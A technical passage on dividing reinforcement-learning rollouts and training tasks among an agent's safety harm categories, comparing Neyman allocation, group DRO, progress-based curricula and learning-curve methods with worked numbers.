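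### More tasks or more rollouts per task

VIP and DUET take the batch of tasks as given and reduce the noise within each task. But another batch would have contained different tasks, and that is a source of noise too. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the two. With B rollouts in total and m on each task, the variance of the gradient is

(within-task variance + m × between-task variance)/B

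For a fixed B, the variance is lowest at m = 1, when every rollout is on a different task. This is the same clustering problem as in the mock bank, except that ρ is now the between-task share of the total variance. With ρ = 0.1, eight rollouts per task give 1.7 times the variance of the same total number of rollouts on separate tasks.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by comparing one rollout on each of B tasks with eight rollouts on each of B/8 tasks. In both cases they calculated each task's expected score from eight separate rollouts, to keep the comparison fair. Eight rollouts per task gave a noisier gradient at every checkpoint they tested, and the difference was larger when the tasks came from several domains than when they were all mathematics. A mix of payments, leaks and deletions is probably closer to the case with several domains.

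GRPO can't use just one rollout per task, because it would have nothing to compare the score with. POISE uses two rollouts per task and trains a small predictor to estimate the expected score from the model's internal activity. To avoid bias, it compares each rollout's score with a prediction based on the other rollout. With the same computing budget, POISE outperformed DAPO, which used eight rollouts per task, on a mixture of six kinds of task.

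Using more tasks helps less when each new task takes a lot of work to start. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on how well training carries over to new prompts. When every rollout takes the same compute, the bound strongly favours more prompts over more rollouts on each. But a model has to process a prompt before its first rollout and can reuse that work for later ones. When the paper accounts for this, the best number of rollouts per prompt grows as the two-thirds power of the ratio of prompt-processing compute to compute per rollout, so an eightfold increase in the ratio calls for four times as many rollouts. An agent task may also need a fresh copy of a server or a mailbox. Larger groups of rollouts make more sense if several rollouts can share part of that set-up. The case for them is weaker if each rollout needs its own clean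 copy, because the set-up is then repeated every time.

When failures are rare, small groups give the model about as many chances to learn from a failure as large groups do. At a failure rate of 2%, 800 rollouts contain 16 failures on average. Dividing the rollouts into 100 groups of eight produces about 15 mixed groups, and dividing them into 400 groups of two produces nearly 16. The groups of two also cover four times as many tasks in each step, provided that the developer has built that many.

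## When training changes the variances

Failure rates stay fixed within a training step but change over a run, because training is meant to change them. S changes too. Statisticians have good methods for handling unknown variances, but those methods need the variances to stay fixed while the data come in.

### Estimating S while sampling

The simplest method is a pilot, as in the Polish survey. The company estimates every S from a few tasks, then divides the rest of its budget by Neyman's rule. Jourdain and Etoré object to using the pilot only for planning, since its results are also evidence about the failure rates. Each step of their method estimates every S from all the results so far, draws one task from every category, and divides the step's remaining tasks in proportion to W times the estimated S. They prove that the variance approaches Neyman's minimum as the sample grows, provided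 the average step also grows, so that the compulsory draws become a negligible share of the sample.

Suppose the company grades 1,000 tasks in ten steps of 100. The method starts by treating every S as equal, so infrastructure gets about two tasks in the first step. Both will probably go well, which would make its estimated S zero. If no later task fails, infrastructure gets only its one compulsory task in each remaining step and ends with about 11, compared with five if the company knew every S. Without the compulsory tasks, it would stay at two.

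Any such method ends up with a higher variance than Neyman's minimum. Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Monte-Carlo integration of Differentiable functions*, call this kind of excess pseudo-regret and attribute it to not knowing the variations in advance. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, work out how large the excess is by treating allocation as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to learn which slot machines pay well while playing them. One of their two algorithms divides a fixed fraction of the budget evenly among the categories, then assigns the remaining tasks one by one, each where it should reduce the variance most. The other adds a margin to every estimated variance, with a larger margin for categories with few results.

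With k categories and n tasks, both algorithms have an excess variance of at most order k log(n)/n², and no method can do better than order k/n² in the worst case. Neyman's minimum is of order 1/n, so the excess quickly becomes small by comparison as n grows. For four categories and 1,000 tasks, it is about 3% of the minimum, ignoring constants. In simulations with ten strata, the algorithm with margins usually came closest to the ideal split. A greedy version that used its estimates without a margin did worst because it settled on one stratum too early.

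These bounds assume that no S is close to zero, which is a poor assumption for rare harms. Yu and colleagues write that their results hold without it, but that is hard to reconcile with *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012), which proves a worst-case excess of order k^(1/3)/n^(4/3) for any method. The MC-UCB algorithm matches that limit up to logarithmic factors. It samples each stratum in proportion to its size times an upper confidence bound on its S (*Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration*, 2013). Ignoring constants again, this limit gives an excess of about 16% for four categories and 1,000 tasks.

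The larger excess arises, for example, when a category may never fail. If the company runs m of its n tasks there and the true failure rate is zero, those tasks add variance of order m/n². But if the true failure rate is 1/m, there is a 37% chance that the m tasks contain no failure, and stopping there leaves variance of order 1/m². The two terms are equal when m is about n^(2/3), which is 100 tasks out of 1,000. The constants could easily double or halve that number, but it would still be far more than the five tasks that Neyman's rule allocates to infrastructure.

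### When a small pilot does harm

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2024) studies experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman's rule gives a higher variance than an even split whenever one group's S is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. The invented agent's S for payments is 1.38 times its S for leaks, so if the two categories were equally common, a pilot of 20 tasks would probably be too small for the rule to help. The range is wider for outcomes with occasional extreme values, such as rare failures.

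With two groups, Neyman's rule can at best halve the variance of an even split, while the loss from a misleading pilot has no upper limit. Cai and Rafi also examined ten completed experiments from an economics registry and found that the two groups often had similar standard deviations, so the rule would often have reduced the variance very little.

Adding stages and re-estimating the standard deviations between them can help. Zhao (2023) does this for experiments in *Adaptive Neyman Allocation*, and found on data from a social media site that a few stages were enough to make it practical.

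But all these methods assume that S is fixed. Hait, whose strata can be safety categories, also assumes that each stratum's mean stays the same. Under that assumption, pooling all the results is right, because the first result is as informative as the last. During training, however, the early results come from a model that has since changed. Suppose the agent fails on 40% of a category's first 500 rollouts and 5% of the next 500. The pooled failure rate is 22.5%, which gives an S of 0.42, nearly twice the current value of 0.22. Another 500 rollouts at 5% would only lower the pooled S to 0.37.

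### How S moves as the agent improves

As training lowers a category's failure rate from 95% to 50% and then to 5%, its standard deviation, S, rises from 0.22 to 0.50 and falls back to 0.22. Neyman's rule therefore gives the same number of tasks to a category with a 95% failure rate as to an equally common one with a 5% rate. This is correct for measurement, because the two rates are equally hard to estimate, but awkward for training. The category that fails 95% of the time may need easier tasks or worked examples, while the one that fails 5% of the time may only need an occasional check.

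When failure rates are below 50%, the rule partly corrects itself, because reducing a category's failure rate also reduces its standard deviation and so shifts rollouts to other categories. For example, two equally common categories with failure rates of 40% and 10% have standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.30, so the rule gives them 62% and 38% of the rollouts. If training then cuts the first category's failure rate to 5% and leaves the second at 10%, the split becomes 42% and 58%.

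When failure rates are above 50%, the effect reverses. If two categories fail 95% and 70% of the time, the worse one gets only 32% of the rollouts. It will probably improve more slowly and fall further behind, and it gets the larger share only once the other category's failure rate falls below 5%. If a team starts from a very unsafe model, the worse category could get the smaller share for much of the run.

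A developer also has to act on measurements that are somewhat old. The next table gives the variance of each split relative to that of the best split at the time, for the earlier categories that start at 40% and 10%.

| Split between the two categories | Failure rates of 40% and 10% | Failure rates of 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% and 38% (Neyman, before training) | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 56% and 44% (halfway to even) | 1.01 | 1.08 |
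| 50% and 50% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 42% and 58% (Neyman, after training) | 1.16 | 1.00 |

If a team calculates the Neyman split once and never updates it, the variance starts about 5% lower than under an even split and ends 14% higher.

Delay can also make the failure rates oscillate, especially under rules that react strongly. Suppose every round of training goes entirely to the category with the larger S, halving that category's failure rate and doubling the other's. Starting from 40% and 12%, with up-to-date measurements, the rates move to 20% and 24%, then back to 40% and 12%, and so on. If the measurements are one round old, the first category swings between 10% and 80% and the second between 6% and 48%. Real training is much less abrupt, and Neyman's rule reacts less strongly. A fall in one failure rate from 40% to 5% moved its split by only 20 percentage points.

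A relapse is harder to notice. If the rule stops sampling a category, the estimate for that category stays at its last value, and the team can't detect any change in the agent's behaviour there. In a batch of 1,024 rollouts, Neyman's split gives infrastructure about five. If the agent's failure rate on infrastructure rose to 5%, the team would need 59 rollouts, or 12 training steps, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

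### Training for the worst group

A developer could instead put more weight on the categories where the agent does badly. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this by minimising the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues at Tencent applied it to GRPO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, training three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

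Their groups are based on the model's recent success rate rather than on fixed topics. The software tracks how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over recent visits, and sorts the problems by this average into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A problem changes bins as the model improves, but only after its average has crossed the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

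Binning gets around the changing variances because problems in the same bin have similar success rates, so a bin's S stays roughly constant while its membership changes. But a bin could contain both leaks and deletions, so a safety team couldn't attach a severity weight to it. Using ten bins within each of four harm categories would solve that, but the team would have to estimate 40 groups instead of ten.

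The eight-attempt measure would also need to change. An agent that acts unsafely half the time still has a 99.6% chance of at least one safe attempt in eight, so the measure would put the task in the top bin. A safety team should use the failure rate itself, or the chance that all eight attempts are safe.

The first of the two methods, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running score for each bin. At every step the new score is 88% of the old one plus 12% of the bin's current average loss. The bin's weight is then

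weight = exp(0.65 × score)

with a cap of 15. Because the score uses the average loss per problem and not the total, a common bin doesn't get a high weight just for being common. The software draws problems as before and multiplies their advantages by the weight, so every bin keeps producing measurements even when its weight is low.

Panaganti and colleagues show that exponential weights like these amount to minimising a smoothed version of the worst group's loss. With B groups and η in place of 0.65, it is

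(1/η) × log Σ exp(ηL)

where L is a group's loss. This exceeds the worst group's loss by at most log(B)/η. For ten bins and η = 0.65 that gap is 3.5, which is large if the losses lie between 0 and 1, so the objective is still far from a pure worst-case one.

"Loss" here means the GRPO objective with its sign reversed, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, rather than simply the failure rate. A problem whose rollouts all fail therefore contributes only the drift penalty. That may explain why, later in training, the weights were highest for bins where 60–90% of sets of eight attempts contained a success, rather than for the hardest bins. If the attempts are independent, the model solves these problems in only 11–25% of single attempts, so they are still fairly hard.

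### Moving rollouts between groups

The second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes the number of rollouts per problem instead of the weights. Each bin gets between 2 and 12 rollouts per problem, and the average over the batch must equal the baseline's 4. A bandit algorithm tries different numbers for each bin, with a penalty on every rollout to keep the total within the budget.

Panaganti and colleagues also prove that Neyman's rule, which they call a square-root law, minimises their measure of gradient noise. But their algorithm never applies it. The algorithm's published objective favours the rollout counts with the lowest measured loss, although, according to an appendix, a measure of variance guided the choice in practice. For the three models, from smallest to largest, the resulting split reduced the estimated average standard error by 37%, 23% and 33% compared with using four rollouts for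 every problem.

They report that at one point over 80% of the 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts went to bins that held less than 20% of the problems. This is impossible under their limits of 2 to 12 rollouts per problem. Even if a fifth of the problems got 12 rollouts each and the rest got 2, that fifth would receive only 60% of the total. They probably calculated the 80% figure by adding up rollouts per problem across bins without weighting by the number of problems in each bin.

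Both methods beat ordinary GRPO for every model on all six benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over eight attempts, and the overall pass@8, which is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

| Model and measure | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 50.6% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| 1.7B, pass@8 | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 72.1% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
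| 4B, pass@8 | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 73.5% | 76.2% | 77.9% |
| 8B, pass@8 | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The headline gains of 9–13% are relative improvements in pass@8, or 5–7 percentage points. Each run's score is from its best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the results for all three methods. Panaganti and colleagues haven't tested the two methods together.

A smaller study on the MATH benchmark is more relevant to a safety team because it measured accuracy in the worst group. That accuracy was 33.9% with ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that used class-based groups, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. Harm categories are more like classes than difficulty bins, so the 37.7% result may be the best guide to what weighting them would achieve. However, the class-based version was less stable, and its weights collapsed onto about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept about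 24 active.

### Weighting by loss or by variance

Suppose three equally common categories have failure rates of 95%, 50% and 5%. The next table compares Neyman's split with exponential weights that use the failure rate as the loss.

| Failure rate | Neyman | Exponential, η = 0.65 | Exponential, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 43% | 90% |
| 50% | 53% | 32% | 9% |
| 5% | 23% | 24% | 1% |

Weighting by loss distinguishes the hopeless category from the nearly solved one, which Neyman's rule can't do. But it also changes the objective, whereas Neyman's rule with weighting back only reduces noise. A team that weights by loss is choosing to count a failure more heavily in categories where failures are common.

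This priority is questionable for harms. The invented agent fails most often at destructive actions and least often at infrastructure, so loss weights would be highest for destructive actions and lowest for infrastructure. If each failure rate is multiplied by its severity weight, the expected damage per task is 20 for infrastructure, 2 for destructive actions, 0.15 for leaks and 0.10 for payments, and worst-group training would concentrate on infrastructure. But these losses cover such a wide range that even η = 0.65 would put practically all the weight on infrastructure, so the team would have to rescale the losses or cap the weights.

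Weighting by loss can also waste effort on failures that training can't remove. If a faulty grader rejects 20% of safe rollouts in one category, that category's measured failure rate never falls below 20%, and it may remain the worst group for the rest of the run. Neyman's rule has a milder form of the same problem, since the category's S stays at 0.40. Neither rule accounts for how fast a category is improving, which learning-progress curricula are meant to measure.

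### Safeguards and their costs

Moving averages discard old results gradually, which suits a changing model better than pooling all results equally. With 12% of the weight on the newest batch, as in Prompt-GDRO, the random error in the average is about a quarter of the error in a single batch. However, the average lags behind sudden changes. If a failure rate fell suddenly from 40% to 5%, the average would still be 23% after five steps and 8% after 20.

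Rare categories need a longer averaging window. At five infrastructure rollouts per step, this average contains about as much information as 80 rollouts, and with a failure rate of 2% there is a 20% chance that 80 rollouts include no failures. A longer window would reduce that risk, but the team would take longer to notice a relapse.

A floor helps with both problems. If infrastructure got at least 2% of each 1,024-rollout batch, or about 20 rollouts, the team would need three steps instead of 12 for a 95% chance of seeing a relapse to 5%. A smaller relapse, to 1%, would still take about 300 rollouts, or 15 steps, to see with the same probability. If gradient noise is proportional to S, the floor would raise the variance of the overall gradient by only about 1%. The greedy algorithm's poor results in Yu and colleagues' simulations are another reason to have a floor.

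Delayed regrouping keeps chance results from moving tasks between bins, but it leaves some tasks in the wrong bin. With a boundary at 50% and a margin of five points, a task that has improved from 45% to 54% stays in the lower bin. A wider margin makes the groups more stable but less accurate.

The extra computation is a smaller concern. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that calculates advantages took 0.04 seconds per step with ordinary GRPO, 0.36 with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues say the added time contributes to slower training.

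The easiest safeguard is to move only part of the way towards the Neyman split. Cai and Rafi tested several ways of pulling the split back towards an even one when the pilot is small, and the same idea works when the estimates are out of date. In the example with failure rates of 40% and 10%, going halfway loses little precision at the start and roughly halves the penalty if the team never updates the split.

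## When the goal is to learn and not to measure

A team with up-to-date variance estimates can still allocate training badly, because a category's outcomes can vary widely while its failure rate improves slowly. To allocate training well, the team needs each category's learning curve, which is its failure rate as a function of the amount of training on it.

### A learning curve in place of the variance

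Suppose that n training tasks in a category bring its failure rate down to

a × n^(−b)

Here a sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. Doubling the training halves the failure rate if b is 1, and lowers it by 29% if b is 0.5. The team wants to minimise the overall failure rate, Σ W × a × n^(−b), and if one task costs c, then Σ cn must equal the budget. With a multiplier λ on the budget, setting the derivative for each n to zero gives

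−W × a × b × n^(−b−1) + λc = 0

If every category has the same b, the best n is therefore proportional to

(W × a × b/c)^(1/(b+1))

With b = 1, this is again a square-root rule, but the share W is now under the root along with the price. This is because an average failure rate contains W only once, while the variance of a survey estimate contains W², whose root is W. Other things equal, a category with 1% of use now gets about 1/8 as much as one with 60%, compared with 1/60 as much under Neyman's rule.

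The height of the curve, a, replaces the spread, S. If the invented agent reaches its failure rate in each category after the same amount of training, a is proportional to p. The next table gives the resulting splits when all tasks cost the same.

| | Neyman | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 63.7% | 47.5% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Leaks | 23.1% | 23.7% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Destructive actions | 12.7% | 26.0% | 24.0% | 22.2% |
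| Infrastructure | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Failures left by Neyman's split, relative to the best | – | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

Destructive actions, where the agent fails most often, get about twice their Neyman share. Still, Neyman's rule does well in the last row. He and colleagues reported exponents of 0.41 for mathematics and 0.26 for coding agents. With curves that shallow, Neyman's split would leave only a few per cent more failures than the best one. That holds only if every category's curve is equally steep.

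Severity weights multiply W, so they are under the root too. With b = 1 and a weight of 1,000, infrastructure gets 34% of the training, compared with 65.5% of a measurement sample. Cutting the weight to 100 lowers infrastructure's share of the training to 14%. A wrong severity weight therefore distorts a training mix less than it distorts an evaluation.

The derivative condition also gives a check that needs no curve fitting. At the best split, the money spent on a category is proportional to W × b × its remaining failure rate. If all the curves are equally steep, each category's share of the spending should equal its share of the remaining failures, or of the remaining damage if the team uses severity weights. If infrastructure received 10% of the spending and still accounts for 41% of the expected damage, it probably needs more training, unless its curve is much flatter than the others.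 The check excludes failures that training can't remove, such as false failures from a faulty grader.

### Two categories with the same variance

Suppose two categories are equally common and equally severe, and the agent fails 20% of the time in both. Their standard deviations are equal, so Neyman's rule divides 1,000 training tasks evenly between them. But after n training tasks in a category, the failure rate falls in proportion to exp(−n/500) in the first and exp(−n/5,000) in the second, so the first improves ten times as fast at the start.

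| Split of 1,000 tasks | Fast category | Slow category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the fast category | 2.7% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Even (Neyman at the start) | 7.4% | 18.1% | 12.7% |
| Neyman, updated every 100 tasks | 8.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 91 fast, 909 slow | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| All in the slow category | 20.0% | 16.4% | 18.2% |

Putting every task in the fast category gives the best average. Updating the Neyman split makes the average slightly worse, because it moves tasks to the slow category as the fast one improves.

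Unlike Neyman's proportions, the best split also depends on the budget. Training in the slow category becomes worthwhile after 1,151 tasks in the fast one, because the fast category's failure rate has then fallen to 2%. After that, ten of every eleven tasks should go to the slow category. With a total budget of 5,000 tasks, the slow category should get 70%.

The best allocation also depends on the shape of the learning curves. It can give a category no training at all if the curves are exponential, because their slope at the start is finite. The power law a × n^(−b) is infinitely steep at n = 0, so every category gets some training. A team with only a few noisy measurements may be unable to tell which shape its curves have.

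### Should a safety team accept a category at 20%?

If the two categories are equally common and severe, leaving one at 20% prevents the most harm. Moving 500 tasks from the fast category to the slow one lowers the slow category's failure rate by 1.9 percentage points but raises the fast one's by 4.7, so choosing the even split for the sake of balance results in more total harm.

But the conclusion depends on severity. If a failure in the slow category is more than 1.35 times as bad as one in the fast category, the slow category should get some of the tasks. At three times as bad it should get 362 of the 1,000, and at more than about 12 times as bad it should get all of them. The categories may also harm different people. If the fast category is mistaken payments by the user's own agent and the slow one is leaks of strangers' data, the strangers don't benefit when the average falls because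 there are fewer mistaken payments. Training for the worst group would address this, but in this example it leaves both categories at 16.7%.

A 20% failure rate in one category may also be unacceptable, whatever the average across categories. If the company won't release an agent that fails more than 10% of the time in any category, it needs 347 fast tasks and 3,466 slow ones, nearly four times its budget of 1,000. It could instead train on the fast category and withhold the tools that make the slow category's failures possible, or find out why that category is slow. The tasks may be badly designed, or most of the rollout groups may be silent.

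So the team should probably accept the lopsided split as a way to allocate 1,000 tasks, but not as a reason to release the agent. It also needs to know which category is the fast one. Compared with the even split, guessing right lowers the average by 1.4 points and guessing wrong raises it by 5.5, so the all-or-nothing split is worth choosing only if the team is at least 80% sure of its guess.

### Fitting curves to groups of data

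Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had studied this problem in ordinary prediction before anyone trained agents this way. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) models a group's prediction error as the sum of three terms. The first is a × n^(−b), where n is the number of training examples from that group. The second falls as the whole training set grows, because data from one group can improve predictions for another. The third is a constant floor. Minimising the average error gives the same rule as above, with each group's share proportional to (Wa)^(1/(b+1)).

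They also prove that if groups differ only in size, any group whose share of the population is at most one divided by the number of groups should get at least that share of the allocation. If the four categories had identical curves, this would apply to destructive actions and infrastructure.

Rolf and colleagues then fitted the model to five datasets, each with two groups, such as photographs of animals and of vehicles. The exponent b ranged from 0.02 to 0.54. At b = 0.02, a 1% group would get about 1/56 as much as a 60% group, and at b = 0.54 about 1/14, so the square-root case is optimistic. The two groups in a dataset also had different exponents, so the simple formula doesn't hold. For the animals and vehicles, nearly all the improvement came from a group's own data, while for book reviews the total number of reviews mattered more.

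Over a wide middle range of splits, the average error hardly changed while the errors of the individual groups changed considerably. If a safety team found something similar, which it might, it could favour a category it was worried about without raising the average error much.

The weak point is estimating the curves. Rolf and colleagues fitted them to a pilot of 5,000 book reviews, then used them to choose the split for a new training set that would minimise the larger of the two groups' errors. On average, this did better than an even or proportional split. But across ten different pilots, the recommended share for one group ranged from 0.002% to 82% for a new set of 40,000 reviews, compared with 0.02% to 4% for a set the same size as the pilot. The recommendation from any single pilot was therefore very unreliable when extrapolated to eight times as much data.

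### When the split hardly matters

Sometimes a group's share of the training data has no effect on the model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The slope of accuracy against share ranged from zero to 0.14. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

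Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for these differences: that a group was rare in the original training data, that the model started out poor at it, or that its labels were unbalanced. None consistently predicted the slopes. Because poor starting performance was not a consistent predictor, rules that give more training to categories where the agent does badly are harder to justify. This includes the rule used in the table above, which took the failure rate as a stand-in for a.

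The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups did predict the slopes. In a toy example, a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Its representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Leaving out the high or low digits hurt accuracy on them, but leaving out a colour made little difference. Alloula and colleagues prove that if the representations of two groups with the same label differ by at most ε in total variation distance, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The proof assumes that training leaves the representations fixed, but the correlation also appeared when they trained whole networks.

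A safety team could apply the idea with little effort by running its model on payment and leak tasks and comparing the internal activity. If the two overlapped heavily, the team would have less reason to worry about the split. But nobody seems to have checked this for agents. The experiments used yes-or-no classification and redistributed a fixed amount of data, and reinforcement learning may change the representations. Alloula and colleagues also tried power-law fits, found them unstable, and warn against precise recommendations such as a 35/65 split.

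### Buying data with a learning curve

Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, built a system that does use fitted curves to decide what data to buy. It calls the groups slices. For each slice it trains models on samples of different sizes, fits a power law to the resulting losses, and then chooses how many examples d to add to the s it already has. It minimises

Σ a(s + d)^(−b) + λ × Σ max(0, loss/average loss − 1)

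subject to Σ cd = budget. The second term penalises slices that do worse than average, and λ (here a setting and not the budget multiplier) controls how much that matters. The formula gives every slice equal weight, but a safety team could multiply each term in the first sum by Wv.

The cost of collecting an example can differ between slices. In one test, Tae and Whang paid online workers four cents per image to find photographs of faces, and measured each slice's cost by how long a search took. An image of an Indian woman took about 50% longer to find than one of a Black man, so the system treated it as 1.5 times as expensive.

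Adding data to one slice can shift the curves of the others, so the system can also add data in rounds and refit the curves between rounds. On ten kinds of clothing that started with 200 images each, adding 6,000 images in a single round lowered the loss from 0.423 to 0.327, and adding them in nine rounds lowered it to 0.300. The single-round version added 2,203 images of one item, compared with 1,495 in the nine-round version.

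In a separate test with 3,000 new images, Slice Tuner modestly reduced the loss, from 0.355 with equal amounts of every item to 0.341. The average gap between an item's loss and the overall loss fell more, from 0.230 to 0.173. On another dataset, the simple strategies needed budgets 15–100% larger to match Slice Tuner's loss.

Choosing λ poses the same dilemma as the two categories. Raising λ from 0 to 10 on the clothing images reduced the average gap from 0.160 to 0.112 but increased the loss from 0.284 to 0.317. At λ = 10, five of the ten items got no new images.

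Slice Tuner beat acquiring equal amounts of data for every slice even when each slice started with only 30 images and the learning curves were visibly unreliable. Tae and Whang explain that the system needs only the curves' relative heights and slopes. However, their networks were tiny, and estimating the curves took about half an hour. A team training agents would need reinforcement-learning runs to estimate them.

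### Following measured progress

A team can avoid fitting curves by watching which categories are improving. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, a paper from Alibaba, do this during GRPO training. PAC scores each kind of task by

(1 + progress) × average size of the advantage

To measure progress, it fits a straight line to the task's average reward over the last 16 training steps, then divides the slope by the sum of all the tasks' slopes, ignoring their signs. The second factor is the average absolute GRPO advantage over the same steps.

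That second factor is closely related to Neyman's rule. With scores of 0 and 1, the average absolute advantage in a group is exactly twice the group's standard deviation. In the earlier group with six safe rollouts and two unsafe ones, the average absolute advantage is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.43. We can therefore read PAC as a variance score that recent improvement scales up or down.

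The scores are noisy, so PAC keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution for each task's usefulness. To fill each place in the batch, it draws one random value from every task's distribution and picks the task with the highest value, a method called Thompson sampling. A task PAC hasn't tried lately has a wider distribution, so PAC still picks it sometimes. PAC samples all tasks equally for the first 50 steps to collect evidence, and it widens every distribution a little after each step because the model keeps changing.

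In the example with two categories at 20%, the variance scores start out equal, but the fast category has ten times the slope. A rough calculation with PAC's published settings gives the fast category about four fifths of the draws if the slopes are noise-free, compared with half under Neyman's rule.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues compared PAC with uniform sampling and with two methods, SEC and DUMP, that use only the size of the advantage. The scores are averages over three runs.

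| Setting and model | Uniform | SEC | DUMP | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 3B | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.255 | 0.302 |
| Puzzles, 7B | 0.331 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.369 |
| Maths, code and logic, 7B | 0.435 | 0.472 | 0.487 | 0.517 |
| Maths, code and logic, 32B | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.589 | 0.600 |

PAC also reached the best competitor's final score in fewer steps, a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.6 times. The gain for the largest model is about the size of the variation between runs.

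It is harder to say how much of this comes from measuring progress. Removing the progress term lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the mixed tasks from 0.517 to 0.472, the largest drop of any change the team tested. However, that version's results match SEC's to three decimals on all five benchmarks, though the two methods are supposed to choose tasks differently, so one set of numbers may have been copied from the other.

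Another reason for doubt is that, in one logged run, PAC first concentrated on logic puzzles and later moved most of the budget back to mathematics and code.

| | Steps 51–100 | Steps 151–200 | Steps 251–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic's share of the batch | 58% | 59% | 26% |
| Size of advantage, logic | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Size of advantage, mathematics | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Progress, logic | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
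| Progress, mathematics | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The paper attributes the shift away from logic to falling progress. But when the budget moved, logic's progress was still higher than mathematics', and its advantages had fallen to half the size. A rule that used only the advantages would also have moved the budget. In this run, the progress term mainly increased logic's share of the budget early on.

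For harm categories, PAC has a more serious problem with relapses. If a category's score is getting worse, its slope is negative and PAC samples it less. In the extreme case, where one category is deteriorating and the others are flat, its normalised slope is −1 and its usefulness is zero. A safety team would want to sample that category more, and could do so by ignoring the sign of the slope. It would also have to add severity weights, which PAC lacks. *Actor-Curator* (2026), a related method, has an obvious place for them because its goal is the expected score over a fixed evaluation distribution, which the team could choose to reflect W and v.

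The slope of a failure rate is hard to estimate when failures are rare. If the infrastructure category gets five rollouts per step and the agent fails 2% of the time, the change in failure rate over a 16-step window has a standard error of about five percentage points. With 512 rollouts per step, a quarter of PAC's batch, the standard error is still half a point. Rare categories need longer windows, but PAC did badly with those. On the puzzles, it scored 0.302 with a 16-step window, 0.240 with 256 steps and 0.238 with four, and the last two scores are worse than uniform sampling's. Yu, Zheng and colleagues did not test PAC on safety tasks, and they say that sparser or noisier rewards may need a different way of estimating progress.

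### What it would take to measure the curves

Developers already score safety by category. For example, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models on illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive requests. But a comparison of finished models gives only one point on each learning curve, and plotting the full curve requires the same scores at many stages of training.

The largest public study of such curves covers mathematics. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. The fraction of the possible gain that a model has achieved after compute C is

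1/(1 + (h/C)^k)

where h is the compute that achieves half the gain and k sets the steepness. They fitted this to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 closely. To get the points, they tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each.

The rule at the start of this section can fail when the curve is S-shaped, because setting a derivative to zero can then find the worst split instead of the best. Suppose two identical categories have h equal to 1,000 tasks and k equal to 2. With 1,000 tasks in total, an even split achieves 20% of the possible gain in each category. Putting all the tasks in one category achieves 50% there and nothing in the other, an average of 25%. With 4,000 tasks, the even split is better, averaging 80% against 47%. A team with a small budget might do better to finish one category before starting the next.

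Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because the early part of the curve was unstable. Training on a rare harm category may never get past that part. They also found that the order and selection of training problems mostly affected how fast a model improved and had little effect on its performance ceiling. If that held for harms, a better mix would save compute without making the final agent much safer. It may not hold, because their training problems were far more alike than payments and server outages are.

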